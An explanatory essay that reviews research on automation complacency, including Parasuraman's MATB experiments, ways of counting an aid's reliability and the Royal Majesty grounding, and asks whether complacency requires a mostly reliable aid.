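# Does automation complacency require a reliable aid?

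## What are automation complacency and the reliability of an aid?

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too little when supervising it, and so to miss its failures or notice them late. The supervisor may be a pilot with an autopilot, an air traffic controller with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, or a doctor whose computer flags dangerous prescriptions. In each case an automated aid does part of the monitoring or deciding, and the person stays responsible for the result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigations of several major aviation incidents point to complacency as a contributing factor.

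For a long time, the usual explanation for complacency was that users stop checking an aid that is nearly always right because checking almost never reveals a problem. The strong version of this explanation, the prerequisite claim, is that complacency arises only with a mostly reliable aid. The weak version, the graded claim, is that complacency grows as reliability rises, with no minimum needed. An experiment could refute the prerequisite claim without refuting the graded claim. Whether it does depends on how the experimenters defined complacency and reliability, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of either.

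### Complacency

In a review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey identified three features that most definitions of automation complacency share. First, a person is monitoring an automated system. Second, the person checks it less often than some standard requires. Third, performance visibly suffers, meaning that the person misses a failure, reacts late, or acts on bad information.

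Automation complacency requires a duty to monitor, so an airline passenger who ignores the autopilot is not complacent. It also requires checking too little by some standard. Infrequent checking can be enough, since a gauge that drifts over hours does not need a look every minute. The right standard is disputed, because ignoring a good aid can be a sensible use of attention. Complacency must also cause a visible loss in performance, which gives an experimenter something to measure.

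Not every definition includes all three elements. Singh, Tiwari and Singh define complacency only by its outcome, as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which instead treats complacency as a state of mind, a self-satisfaction based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state".

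Merritt and colleagues find it somewhat circular to infer complacency only from errors, since complacency is supposed to explain the errors. They focus instead on a lack of attention to the automated task. If complacency is defined by errors, someone who looks at a gauge but fails to register a change counts as complacent, and someone who never looks does not count as long as nothing breaks. Some researchers use eye tracking to record where people look, but many experiments measure only missed or late detections. These are evidence of too little checking, but they can have other causes.

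### Trust and automation bias

Trust is the user's belief that the aid will perform well, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Complacency is different from too much trust. Merritt and colleagues point out that workload can pull attention away from an aid even when trust is low. For example, a controller who thinks poorly of a warning system may still leave it unwatched while handling a rush of traffic.

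The same paper has data on this from an online survey of 475 people. The survey measured their attitudes to workload and to monitoring automation, and their general propensity to trust machines. It also included an older complacency questionnaire that mostly concerns trust (one item compares the safety of a cash machine with that of a human teller). The respondents then estimated how often they would check various automated systems in imagined situations of high workload. Attitudes to monitoring correlated moderately with these estimates (r = −0.42 with complacency) and improved the prediction beyond every other measure in the study, including the propensity to trust. This is fairly weak support, because people's estimates may differ from how often they actually check. The result also doesn't make trust irrelevant, since Merritt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who trusted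 an aid more monitored it less effectively.

Automation bias is using an aid's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning lit up. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire alert.

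An omission error looks exactly like complacency, and authors differ on how to separate complacency from automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. Merritt and colleagues list both omission and commission errors among the typical results of complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

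The label probably matters less than the kind of failure. To catch a silent failure, the user has to check the raw information without being prompted. Wrong advice can at least prompt the user to examine the evidence.

Complacency and automation bias are both forms of what Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, which is overreliance on automation that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They called the opposite problem disuse, which is neglect of an aid that could help, and said that false alarms commonly cause it.

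### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Most of the experiments on complacency run on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified flight simulation for a desktop computer. Comstock and Arnegard (1992), in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*, describe the original NASA version. It puts several tasks that resemble aircrew work into separate windows on one screen, and people who are not pilots can learn it. The battery also has a radio task, but the classic complacency experiments use the other three:

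- Tracking. The person uses a joystick to keep a moving target in the centre of a window.
- Fuel management. Two main tanks should each hold 2,500 units of fuel, and they drain continuously, by default at 800 units a minute. The person refills them by switching eight pumps on and off, and the pumps sometimes fail.
- System monitoring. Four gauges have pointers that fluctuate around the middle of a scale. Now and then a pointer shifts and fluctuates around a point above or below the middle, and the person has to notice this and press the key for that gauge.

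The battery is still in use. NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* is a later release in which the tasks can run automatically or by hand. Vogl (2024) describes a version from a US Army laboratory.

To study complacency, an experimenter has an automated aid monitor the gauges while the person handles the joystick and the fuel pumps, which compete for attention. In the experiments in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, a script produces 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments in each ten-minute block. When the aid catches one, a red warning light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. When the script makes the aid fail, a green "OK" light stays on while the pointer sits off centre, and the person has ten seconds to press the right key before the fault clears by itself. The displaced pointer is the only sign of the fault, so a person busy with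 the pumps may never learn that it occurred.

The experimenters told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the monitoring was automated, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The detection rate is the share of the aid's failures that the person notices in time. A low rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a person might catch only 60% of failures through neglect or because the gauges are hard to read. Experimenters therefore compare it with a manual baseline, which is how well people detect malfunctions when they do the same task under the same load without the aid. A detection rate well below that baseline suggests complacency. Experimenters can also measure the joint performance of person and aid. If the aid handles nine of 16 malfunctions and the person catches four of the remaining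 seven, together they handle 13, or 81%.

The baseline in the 1992 report came from ten minutes of manual practice on all three tasks. Participants then spent 100 minutes with the automation over four sessions, so fatigue could explain some of a later decline. A person working by hand also faces 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, while the aid leaves only two or seven to detect, depending on the condition, and people may be worse at spotting rare events with or without automation. When a block has only two malfunctions to detect, a single miss cuts the detection rate from 100% to 50%, so only averages over many blocks and people are of much use.

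### Counting reliability

Reliability is how often the aid is right, which can be measured in more than one way. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, use the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detects, as the 1992 report does. In the 1992 report, the high-reliability aid detected 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) and the low-reliability aid detected nine (56.25%). All the errors described are misses, so the red light never comes on for a healthy gauge.

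Much of the research on alarms and decision aids counts differently. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, pooled 12 experiments and used the percentage of all the aid's judgements that were correct. This count needs four numbers: hits (the aid alerts and there is a problem), misses (a problem and no alert), false alarms (an alert and no problem) and correct rejections (no alert and no problem). The formula is

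reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / (hits + misses + false alarms + correct rejections).

Suppose that a session has 100 intervals, 16 of which contain a malfunction. An aid catches nine of the 16 malfunctions and never raises a false alarm, so it judges those nine intervals and all 84 normal ones correctly. Its reliability is 56% if measured as the share of malfunctions it catches, or 93% if measured as the share of all intervals it judges correctly.

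The table sets this aid beside three others, all facing the same 100 intervals.

| Aid | Malfunctions caught | All judgements correct | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 9 of 16, no false alarms | 56% | 93% | 100% | 92% |
| Catches 14 of 16, no false alarms | 87.5% | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Catches 16 of 16, 7 false alarms | 100% | 93% | 70% | 100% |
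| Never alerts | 0% | 84% | no alerts | 84% |

An aid that does nothing is correct 84% of the time because most intervals are normal, so 93% is less impressive than it sounds. The figure also depends on how many intervals the session is divided into. If the same 16 malfunctions were spread over 1,000 intervals, the aid that catches nine would be correct in 993 intervals, or 99.3% of the time.

This problem also arises outside the laboratory. Rein and colleagues examined whether a conflict probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close, was accurate enough for controllers to do better with it than without it. Its accuracy was above the threshold they had estimated from earlier experiments when they counted every time it correctly gave no warning, but below it when they counted none of these silences. They suggest that a correct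 response should raise the score only to the extent that it tells the controller something useful. That seems right, but it requires a judgement about which silences are useful.

The last two columns of the table are closer to what a user needs to know. They show the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct, and the negative predictive value, which is the share of silent intervals with no malfunction. With the aid that catches nine of 16 malfunctions, every red light means a real malfunction, so the user can believe its alerts. But seven of its 91 silent intervals, or one in 13, contain a malfunction. Silence is still informative, since the chance of a malfunction is 16% in any interval and about 8% in a silent one, but that is too high for anyone responsible for the engines to treat silence as an all-clear.

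The aid with seven false alarms also gets 93% of its judgements correct, but has the reverse pattern of errors. An operator can safely rely on its silence but needs to check its alerts. The share of alerts that are genuine depends on how common malfunctions are. If only one interval in 1,000 held a malfunction and the rate of false alarms per normal interval stayed the same, about one alert in 84 would be genuine. Parasuraman and Riley trace many ignored alarms to designers who overlooked the base rate of malfunctions when they traded false alarms against misses.

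People seem to respond to alarms and silences separately. In Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), participants did a tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats in images. They adapted their behaviour after alarms to the aid's positive predictive value and, independently, their behaviour after silences to its negative predictive value. Complacency in the MATB involves only the response to silences.

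Complacency with an aid that misses seven malfunctions in 16 seems to refute the claim that complacency requires a reliable aid. A defender of the claim could reply that the aid is mostly right if one counts every moment without a malfunction, and always right when it raises an alert. This reply is not decisive, because the person's job is to catch the malfunctions that the aid misses, and there are many of them. But it does mean that a MATB aid that catches 56% of malfunctions is very different from a diagnostic program that gives the right answer 56% of the time, and the two figures should not be compared directly.

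The experimenter sets an aid's actual reliability. Users act on perceived reliability, which is their own estimate based on what they have heard and seen. Missed failures can distort this estimate. If an aid catches nine of 16 malfunctions (56%) and a participant notices only two of the seven failures, the aid appears to the participant to have caught nine of 11, or 82%. Too little checking can therefore make a poor aid look fairly good, and a person could be complacent because the aid seems reliable when it is not.

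Reliability can also change over time. In the 1992 experiment, some participants had an aid with constant reliability, which caught either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions in every block until the experimenters switched it off for the last 20 minutes. Others had an aid with variable reliability, which alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Over an even number of blocks, the alternating aid catches about 72% of malfunctions, between the two constant rates. If people monitor the alternating aid better than both constant aids, average reliability cannot be the reason.

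## Why was a mostly reliable aid thought to be necessary?

The link between complacency and reliable aids comes mainly from aviation and shipping, where experienced crews sometimes missed clear signs that an automated aid had stopped working. Investigators had to explain why competent people would stop checking the aid, and its long record of success was an obvious possible reason.

The monitor's job also seemed odd. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that designers install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly (recounted in Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to her paper of the same name). An aid that does the job better leaves the operator fewer errors to find.

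### Early accounts in aviation

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began collecting confidential reports from pilots and controllers in April 1976, defines complacency in terms of an unjustified assumption that all is well. The usual citation for this definition is Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*, but the definition does not appear there.

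Billings and colleagues warned that growing automation brought human problems that nobody fully understood. They reprinted a pilot's letter about a ground proximity warning system, which orders the crew to pull up when the aircraft seems too close to the ground. The pilot had flown for several months with a modified version that nearly always worked normally, yet wrote that a few malfunctions were enough to create "a very real doubt in the pilot's mind". Doubt like this should keep crews from becoming complacent about an unreliable aid. But the letter is about how crews respond to alerts, and a crew that doubts the alerts will not necessarily watch the terrain more closely when the system is silent.

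In a 1981 paper, Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, described complacency as a "low index of suspicion". He also wrote, in a passage that the consultancy Aerossurance's page *Complacency* attributes to the same paper, that complacency "is caused by the very things that should prevent accidents", and named experience, training and knowledge. These are qualities of the crew, and the passage does not mention the aid's reliability, though experience might include years of watching an aid succeed.

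Neither definition requires a reliable aid. The assumption that all is well is less justified when the aid often fails, so NASA's wording fits an unreliable aid at least as well as a reliable one.

Later studies of the NASA reports confirmed that crews often failed to monitor. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites an analysis by Mosier and colleagues, who found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that suggested overreliance on automation. The reasons are less clear. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports that Jones and Endsley found distraction by another task to be the most frequent reason pilots failed to monitor. Overreliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category.

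### The Royal Majesty

Researchers often cite the grounding of the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

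The ship had left Bermuda for Boston at noon the day before, steered by an autopilot that took its position from a GPS receiver. About an hour into the voyage, the GPS antenna became disconnected. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed and ignores drift caused by wind and current. It beeped for one second and showed the small letters "DR" and "SOL", but it was in the chart room, where the officer at the main console could not easily see or hear it. The autopilot's designers had not programmed it to recognise the receiver's signal that the data were invalid, so it kept steering by the estimated position while wind and sea pushed the ship off course.

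According to the NTSB, the officers failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same GPS receiver that supplied the electronic map, so the two always agreed. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the true position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS and Loran-C positions that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the investigators concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

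On the last evening, the chief officer took a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. The second officer, who took the next watch, never found the next buoy on the route but told the captain he had seen it. He did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

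The investigators thought the aid's record might explain the missing cross-checks. They wrote that the officers may have considered a second source of position unnecessary "because the GPS had demonstrated sufficient reliability over 3 ½ years". This explanation is tentative and concerns only one crew. The investigators did not mention reliability in their formal finding of probable cause, which listed overreliance on the automation, inadequate training, deficiencies in the equipment and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

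The GPS had also given inaccurate positions before, in episodes called "chopping". The officers could usually recognise these episodes because the radar map moved erratically and an alarm sounded. The alarm did not sound on this voyage because it worked by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed inputs, the two positions were essentially identical.

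The officers had seen the aid fail before, and they may have learned from this to wait for the alarm instead of looking at the receiver. The NTSB called this habit of treating a backup warning as the main source of information "primary/backup inversion", a term from Wiener and Curry. It saw the same habit in the 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet near Detroit, whose crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the position of the flaps and slats themselves. These cases complicate the idea that failures make people check more, since people who have seen an aid fail in one way may watch only for that kind of failure.

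### From repeated success to a missed failure

The earlier view generalizes from cases like this. As an aid keeps working, its user trusts it more and checks it less, so nobody is looking when it finally fails. An aid that often fails should not have this effect, because its user never sees enough successes in a row to build up much trust.

Users also have less reason to keep checking an aid that rarely errs. If an aid errs once in 1,000 outputs, a user who checks every output makes about 1,000 checks for each error found. If it errs once in three, the user finds an error about every three checks and has a good reason to continue.

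Research on trust seemed to support the first step. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray tracked people's trust in a simulated pasteurisation plant, which the participants could control automatically or by hand. Trust fell after a fault and recovered slowly. If trust generally behaves this way, an aid that fails often will fail again before its user's trust has recovered.

A simple model makes the argument more precise. Measure trust on a scale from 0 to 1. Each time the aid handles a malfunction, trust closes a fraction *a* of its distance to 1. Each time the aid fails, trust loses a fraction *b* of its value, where *b* is larger than *a*. If the aid handles a share *r* of malfunctions, average trust settles at

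trust = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*).

With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, trust settles at about 0.995 for an aid that handles 99.9% of malfunctions, 0.58 for one that handles 87.5%, and 0.20 for one that handles 56.25%. The 87.5% and 56.25% rates are from the 1992 MATB experiment.

In this formula, trust rises smoothly with reliability, and no level of reliability stands out as a minimum for complacency. The numbers seem to favor the earlier view, but the model supports only the claim that complacency increases with reliability. The claim that complacency requires a mostly reliable aid also assumes that people check enough until their trust passes some threshold, and that only a mostly reliable aid can raise trust that far.

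In the model, the user also notices every failure. If the user notices only two in seven, trust in the 56.25%-reliable aid settles at 0.47 instead of 0.20.

Trust also only partly determines how much a person checks an aid. Lee and See write in their research review, *Trust in automation*, that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". At a given level of trust, what a person does can also depend on workload, confidence in their own ability and lack of time.

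Lee and See also describe two ways in which trust can fail to match an aid's capabilities. With poor calibration, trust is too high or too low for what the aid can do. With poor resolution, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust, so a user might trust a bad aid almost as much as a good one. They define overtrust as trust that exceeds the aid's capabilities. By that definition, a person can overtrust a poor aid, and it takes less trust to overtrust a poor aid than a good one.

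Experiments by Victor Riley cast more direct doubt on the idea that failures put people off an aid. As Gawron recounts, students had to classify characters as letters or numbers while correcting the position of a marker. They could hand the classification to an aid that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. The share of students using the aid did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the aid the whole time it was failing. Riley measured whether people used the aid, and someone could keep using it while watching it more carefully. But if failures sharply reduced trust, more people would probably have switched the aid off.

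### Experiments with a single failure

Experiments with very reliable aids seemed to confirm the argument. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested people with an aid that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants who had several tasks to do at once noticed the failure, and fewer of them noticed it when it came late in the session than early.

The trust explanation predicts the difference between early and late failures, since people who met the failure late had seen the aid succeed more times first. But they had also been watching for longer, and long watches make people worse at spotting rare signals even without automation. According to Strauch, Bainbridge already expected visual monitoring to deteriorate after about half an hour.

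People may miss failures simply because they are rare. Gouraud and colleagues cite work by Manly and colleagues in which people doing a simple attention task detected a larger share of the signals when signals were more common. A single failure in 30 minutes is a very rare signal, so participants could have missed it even if they didn't trust the aid at all.

De Waard and colleagues (1999) found something similar in a simulated automated highway system, where the car largely drives itself. Half the drivers missed the system's only failure. Because the two tasks were so different, the similar results make it likely that people often miss a rare failure, but they don't explain why. With one failure per person, the study also couldn't distinguish drivers who had stopped monitoring altogether from those who happened to look away at the wrong moment.

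If a failure destroys trust, people should do better at later failures than at the first. Some experiments show this pattern, called the first-failure effect, and others do not. The effect may be absent in some experiments because a person who misses the first failure cannot learn from it. People may also form a view of the aid early and keep it, an idea related to what Singh and colleagues call "premature cognitive commitment".

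The first-failure effect matters outside the laboratory because the first failure may be the only one a pilot or driver ever encounters. Where the effect is real, an experiment that averages over dozens of failures will overestimate how well people catch failures in practice. The effect would also support the claim that complacency requires a mostly reliable aid, since the user of an unreliable aid would encounter the first failure within minutes and monitor properly from then on.

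### A requirement or a tendency?

No author discussed so far says that complacency requires a reliable aid. The aviation safety site SKYbrary lists seven definitions of complacency in use, ranging from overconfidence to loss of situation awareness, and none includes the aid's reliability. Parasuraman and Riley name reliability as one influence on monitoring, along with workload, the aid's consistency and how noticeable its status indicators are.

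Gouraud and colleagues come closer to saying that complacency requires a reliable aid. They write of "the complacency experienced by operators dealing with highly reliable automated systems" and add that operators tend to overtrust systems that fail once in 10 million hours. Both statements associate complacency with reliable systems, but neither rules it out with unreliable ones. The same is true of the title of Bailey and Scerbo (2007), *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*.

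Gouraud and colleagues link complacency to highly reliable systems, citing among other works the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which one of the aids missed seven of every 16 malfunctions. The NTSB cites the same experiment in its account of the Royal Majesty, but for the broader point that people monitor automated systems poorly.

The prerequisite claim therefore seems to be an easy generalisation from this literature, because so many of its examples involve reliable aids. No airline or shipping company would keep a navigation system that failed every few minutes, so when a crew relies too much on automation and has an accident, the automation is almost always a kind that usually works. Such accidents can't show how the same crew would have behaved with a poor aid.

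The single-failure experiments have the same limitation. Only a test of people using an unreliable aid could disprove the claim that complacency requires a reliable one. Molloy and Parasuraman's participants and de Waard's drivers all used aids that failed once, so the results could not have disproved the claim, however many people caught the failure.

These experiments cannot establish the graded claim either, because that requires comparing at least two levels of reliability. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) later compared decision aids that were right 60% of the time with aids that were right 80% of the time. Testing the prerequisite claim requires giving people an aid that fails often and seeing whether they still catch fewer malfunctions than they would by hand.

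## What happened when the aid was made unreliable?

In the early 1990s, researchers at the Catholic University of America in Washington gave people an aid that failed often. Parasuraman and colleagues described the experiment in a 1992 report for the US Navy and published a longer study in 1993, with 40 participants in two experiments. The main experiment in the 1993 paper appears to be the one in the Navy report, so the two publications should count as one piece of evidence.

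An earlier study had tried to produce complacency with a very reliable aid and largely failed. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes the study, in which Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people do a simulated air traffic control task, some with an aid that advised on keeping aircraft apart. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. Participants were slow to respond to the early failure but faster with the late one, whereas growing complacency should have made them slower. The Catholic University researchers suspected that the session was too short and that participants had too little else to do. In their own results, however, the effect appeared within about 20 minutes, so the lack of competing tasks is the better explanation.

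### The experiment

Parasuraman and colleagues ran the MATB experiment with 24 adults, aged 19 to 43. The aid monitored the gauges for ten blocks of ten minutes, and the participants then did two more blocks without it.

Half of the people with a constant aid had a high-reliability one, and the other half had a low-reliability one. Half of those with the alternating aid started at the high level and half at the low one. The table shows how many failures each aid left for its user to catch.

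| Aid | Malfunctions caught per block | Failures left per block | Failures left over ten blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks | 45 |

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives the low level as 52%, but the Navy report gives 56.25%, which is nine catches out of 16. The 52% is probably a slip, because no whole number of catches out of 16 makes 52%.

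The display did little to show participants how unreliable their aid was. When they pressed the right key, the pointer jumped back to the centre and stayed there for a second and a half. When they missed a failure, the fault cleared by itself and the gauge looked normal again. Participants also could not step in early, because the keys did not work while the aid was correcting a malfunction.

### Constant and variable reliability

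According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, participants detected 33% of failures when the aid's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a Navy collection of conference papers, includes two papers from the same laboratory that report almost the same detection rate with an aid, about 32%, and a rate of about 75% by hand.

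Average reliability cannot explain this difference, because the alternating aid's average was between the two constant levels. The researchers had predicted the result because they expected premature cognitive commitment to be stronger with an aid whose reliability never changes.

Parasuraman and colleagues checked several other explanations. The two groups had detected malfunctions equally well by hand, so the users of the alternating aid did not start out as better monitors. Their reaction times were similar, so they did not trade speed for accuracy. They also did not do measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, which suggests that they had not taken attention away from those tasks. However, the evidence on fuel management is weak, and a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. In the laboratory's companion report on the task battery, Parasuraman and colleagues found that fuel scores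 varied so much from person to person that they responded less clearly to changes in workload than the other scores did.

Low detection rates can cancel out the benefit of having an aid. If users of the low-reliability aid caught a third of its failures, in line with the average for both constant aids, the aid would handle nine malfunctions in each block and the person about 2.3 of the remaining seven. Together they would catch 71%, whereas a person working by hand caught about 75%. On this estimate, the aid made monitoring slightly worse, though it may still have helped with the other tasks. With the high-reliability aid, the same detection rate gives a joint performance of 92%.

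The difference between constant and variable reliability was not statistically significant in the first block but was significant in all 11 later blocks. Parasuraman and colleagues say it appeared about 20 minutes after the automation began.

The timing fits the idea that variation in reliability caused the difference. Reliability did not change during the first ten-minute block, so an alternating aid that started at 87.5% was identical to a constant aid at that level. The difference was significant in the next block, after the first switch. Any difference in the first block must have come from chance differences between the people. The Navy report describes the advantage as present early, so there may have been a small initial difference, but it is unlikely to explain much of a gap of almost 50 percentage points.

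Prinzel interprets the 20 minutes as the time complacency took to appear. But in the Navy report, detection with the alternating aid reached a high level quickly and passed 80% after the fourth block, while detection with the constant aids "remained at a low level". The groups seem to have diverged largely because users of the alternating aid improved. Users of the constant aids may have been monitoring poorly from the first block.

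The other experiment in the Navy report also suggests that people may supervise an aid poorly within ten minutes. Participants had one of the three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time, and the experimenters asked them to note small irregularities in the automation's performance. People whose gauge monitoring was automated reported only 40% of the irregularities. But they reported from memory and did not have to act on what they noticed, so the result is weak evidence of how many dangerous failures they would have caught.

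When the experimenters switched the aid off, the people who had used an aid with constant reliability improved but still performed worse than those who had used one with alternating reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that complacency could harm performance after a total breakdown even if the aid had been 99% to 100% reliable until then. That is plausible, but they tested no aid that was more than 87.5% reliable.

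### Monitoring as the only task

In the other experiment in the 1993 paper, which apparently had the remaining 16 participants, people only had to monitor the gauges. They caught nearly all the failures, and the aid's reliability made no difference.

This result shows that the failures were easy enough to see, so the low detection rates in the main experiment must have been at least partly due to the tracking and fuel tasks. The result is weaker evidence about reliability. When people catch nearly everything, one group can hardly do better than another, so an effect of reliability could not have shown up even if there were one.

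Competing tasks might impair monitoring only because they draw people's eyes to another part of the screen. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. Six people used an aid with a constant reliability of 87.5%, and another six used one that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor with the constant aid but not with the alternating one, so centring the gauges did not prevent the problem.

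This replication did not include a constant aid with low reliability. Prinzel explains that the researchers left it out because earlier participants had done equally badly at both constant levels. They kept the high level because they believed complacency was most likely when the operator saw the aid as highly reliable, although the earlier result had cast doubt on the importance of high reliability. Because the replication tested a constant aid only at the high level, it supports the effect of constancy but cannot help decide whether complacency requires a reliable aid.

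Experienced pilots do better than other people but are still prone to complacency. One of the papers in Morrison compares eight pilots with 12 nonpilots on the same simulation. The pilots detected about 70% of malfunctions by hand and about 55% once the gauges were automated. This drop is much smaller than the one from 75% to 32% in the main experiment, which suggests that results from nonpilots may overstate how badly a trained crew would do.

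### How different were the two constant aids?

The Navy report found no significant difference between the high constant group, whose aid missed two malfunctions in every block, and the low constant group, whose aid missed seven. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. The earlier view predicts that the low constant group would watch the gauges more closely.

The groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The report does not give subgroup sizes, but if the 24 participants were divided equally between constant and variable reliability, and the constant group was split in half, each constant reliability level had six people.

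To see what groups of six can reveal, suppose that an experimenter compares two averages with a standard t-test. The uncertainty in the difference, called its standard error, is *s*√(2/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores and *n* is the number of people in each group. With six people per group, the observed difference must be at least 2.23 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. For an experiment to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be about 3.1 standard errors. Measured in standard deviations, this is

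*d* ≈ 3.1 × √(2/6) ≈ 1.8.

With six people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a true difference of about 1.8 standard deviations or more, which is more than twice the 0.8 that psychologists usually call large. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (a value chosen only for illustration), that would be a difference of about 36 points. Anyone designing a cockpit would want to know about a smaller difference, such as true rates of 23% with the high-reliability aid and 43% with the low-reliability one. With the same standard deviation, the experiment would find that difference significant only about one time in three.

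Scores in the high-reliability group were also noisier because each person had only 20 failures to detect over the ten blocks. If someone had a one-in-three chance of catching each failure, luck alone would give their score a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 failures, compared with about six points with 70.

This is less of a problem for the comparison between constant and variable reliability, which had about 12 people on each side and a difference of almost 50 points. Singh and colleagues then found a difference in the same direction with only six people per group, which would be unlikely unless the effect were very large.

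The case against the prerequisite claim requires only that people with the low-reliability aid caught fewer malfunctions than they would have caught by hand, not that the two constant groups were equal. Together, the two constant groups caught about 33% of malfunctions on average. Even if everyone in the high-reliability group had missed every failure, an equally large low-reliability group would have averaged only about 66%, still below the manual rate of 75%. The low-reliability group's true average was probably much lower, because a gap that wide between the two groups would very likely have been significant even with six people in each.

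Later authors have not always reported this result accurately. Merritt and colleagues write that complacency in the 1993 study was greatest with aids of high and constant reliability, although the Navy report found no significant difference between the two constant levels. In the same memorandum, Prinzel first writes that the aid's consistency mattered regardless of its reliability, and later that operators missed failures when the system was highly reliable. Summaries like these may help explain why the link between complacency and reliable aids persisted after an experiment that should have weakened it.

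### A range of reliability levels

May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) tested the aid at a range of reliability levels. Merritt and colleagues, summarizing the study, report that people detected more failures when the aid was less reliable, but even when reliability was low, they did worse than people who did the task by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey write in their review that the study found no lower limit of reliability below which complacency disappeared.

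These later summaries agree that reliability mattered but that complacency did not require much of it. The study supports the claim that complacency varies with reliability and counts against the claim that it requires a reliable aid. It also makes it seem more likely that the null result in the Navy report was a real difference the experimenters missed because their groups were small.

The phrase "no lower limit" needs some caution, because an experiment can test only a few levels of reliability. It can show that complacency persisted at the lowest level tested, but not that it would persist at every lower level. Merritt and colleagues also give no detection rates or numbers of participants, so it is hard to know how large the shortfall at the lowest level was.

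The trend is also hard to interpret. When the number of malfunctions is constant, as in the Navy experiment, a less reliable aid gives its user more failures to detect. People could do better with a worse aid because they trust it less, or because it fails more often. If May and colleagues also kept the number of malfunctions constant, their result would be ambiguous in the same way.

### Instructions and rare failures

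The case against the claim that complacency requires a reliable aid depends on a fair comparison with monitoring by hand. The Navy report's comparison was fair in one respect, because participants had all three tasks to do during the manual practice as well as during the automated blocks. The companion report by Parasuraman and colleagues, which tested eight people, found that monitoring got worse as the experimenters added other tasks, so a baseline from people who only watched the gauges would have made the automated condition look worse than it was.

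The instructions were less well matched. During practice, the experimenters asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks. They later told participants to focus on tracking and fuel management. Participants could reasonably have concluded that the gauges were now the lowest priority, despite the warning that the aid was imperfect. Some of the drop from 75% to 33% may therefore reflect people following instructions.

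The instructions cannot explain the whole result, because people with the alternating aid were given the same ones and still caught 82% of failures. It was therefore possible to favor the other tasks and still watch the gauges well. But the instructions may have had more effect on people whose aid never changed, since nothing about its behavior prompted them to reconsider. Settling the question would require a group that was told to favor the other two tasks and monitored the gauges by hand, which the Navy experiment did not have.

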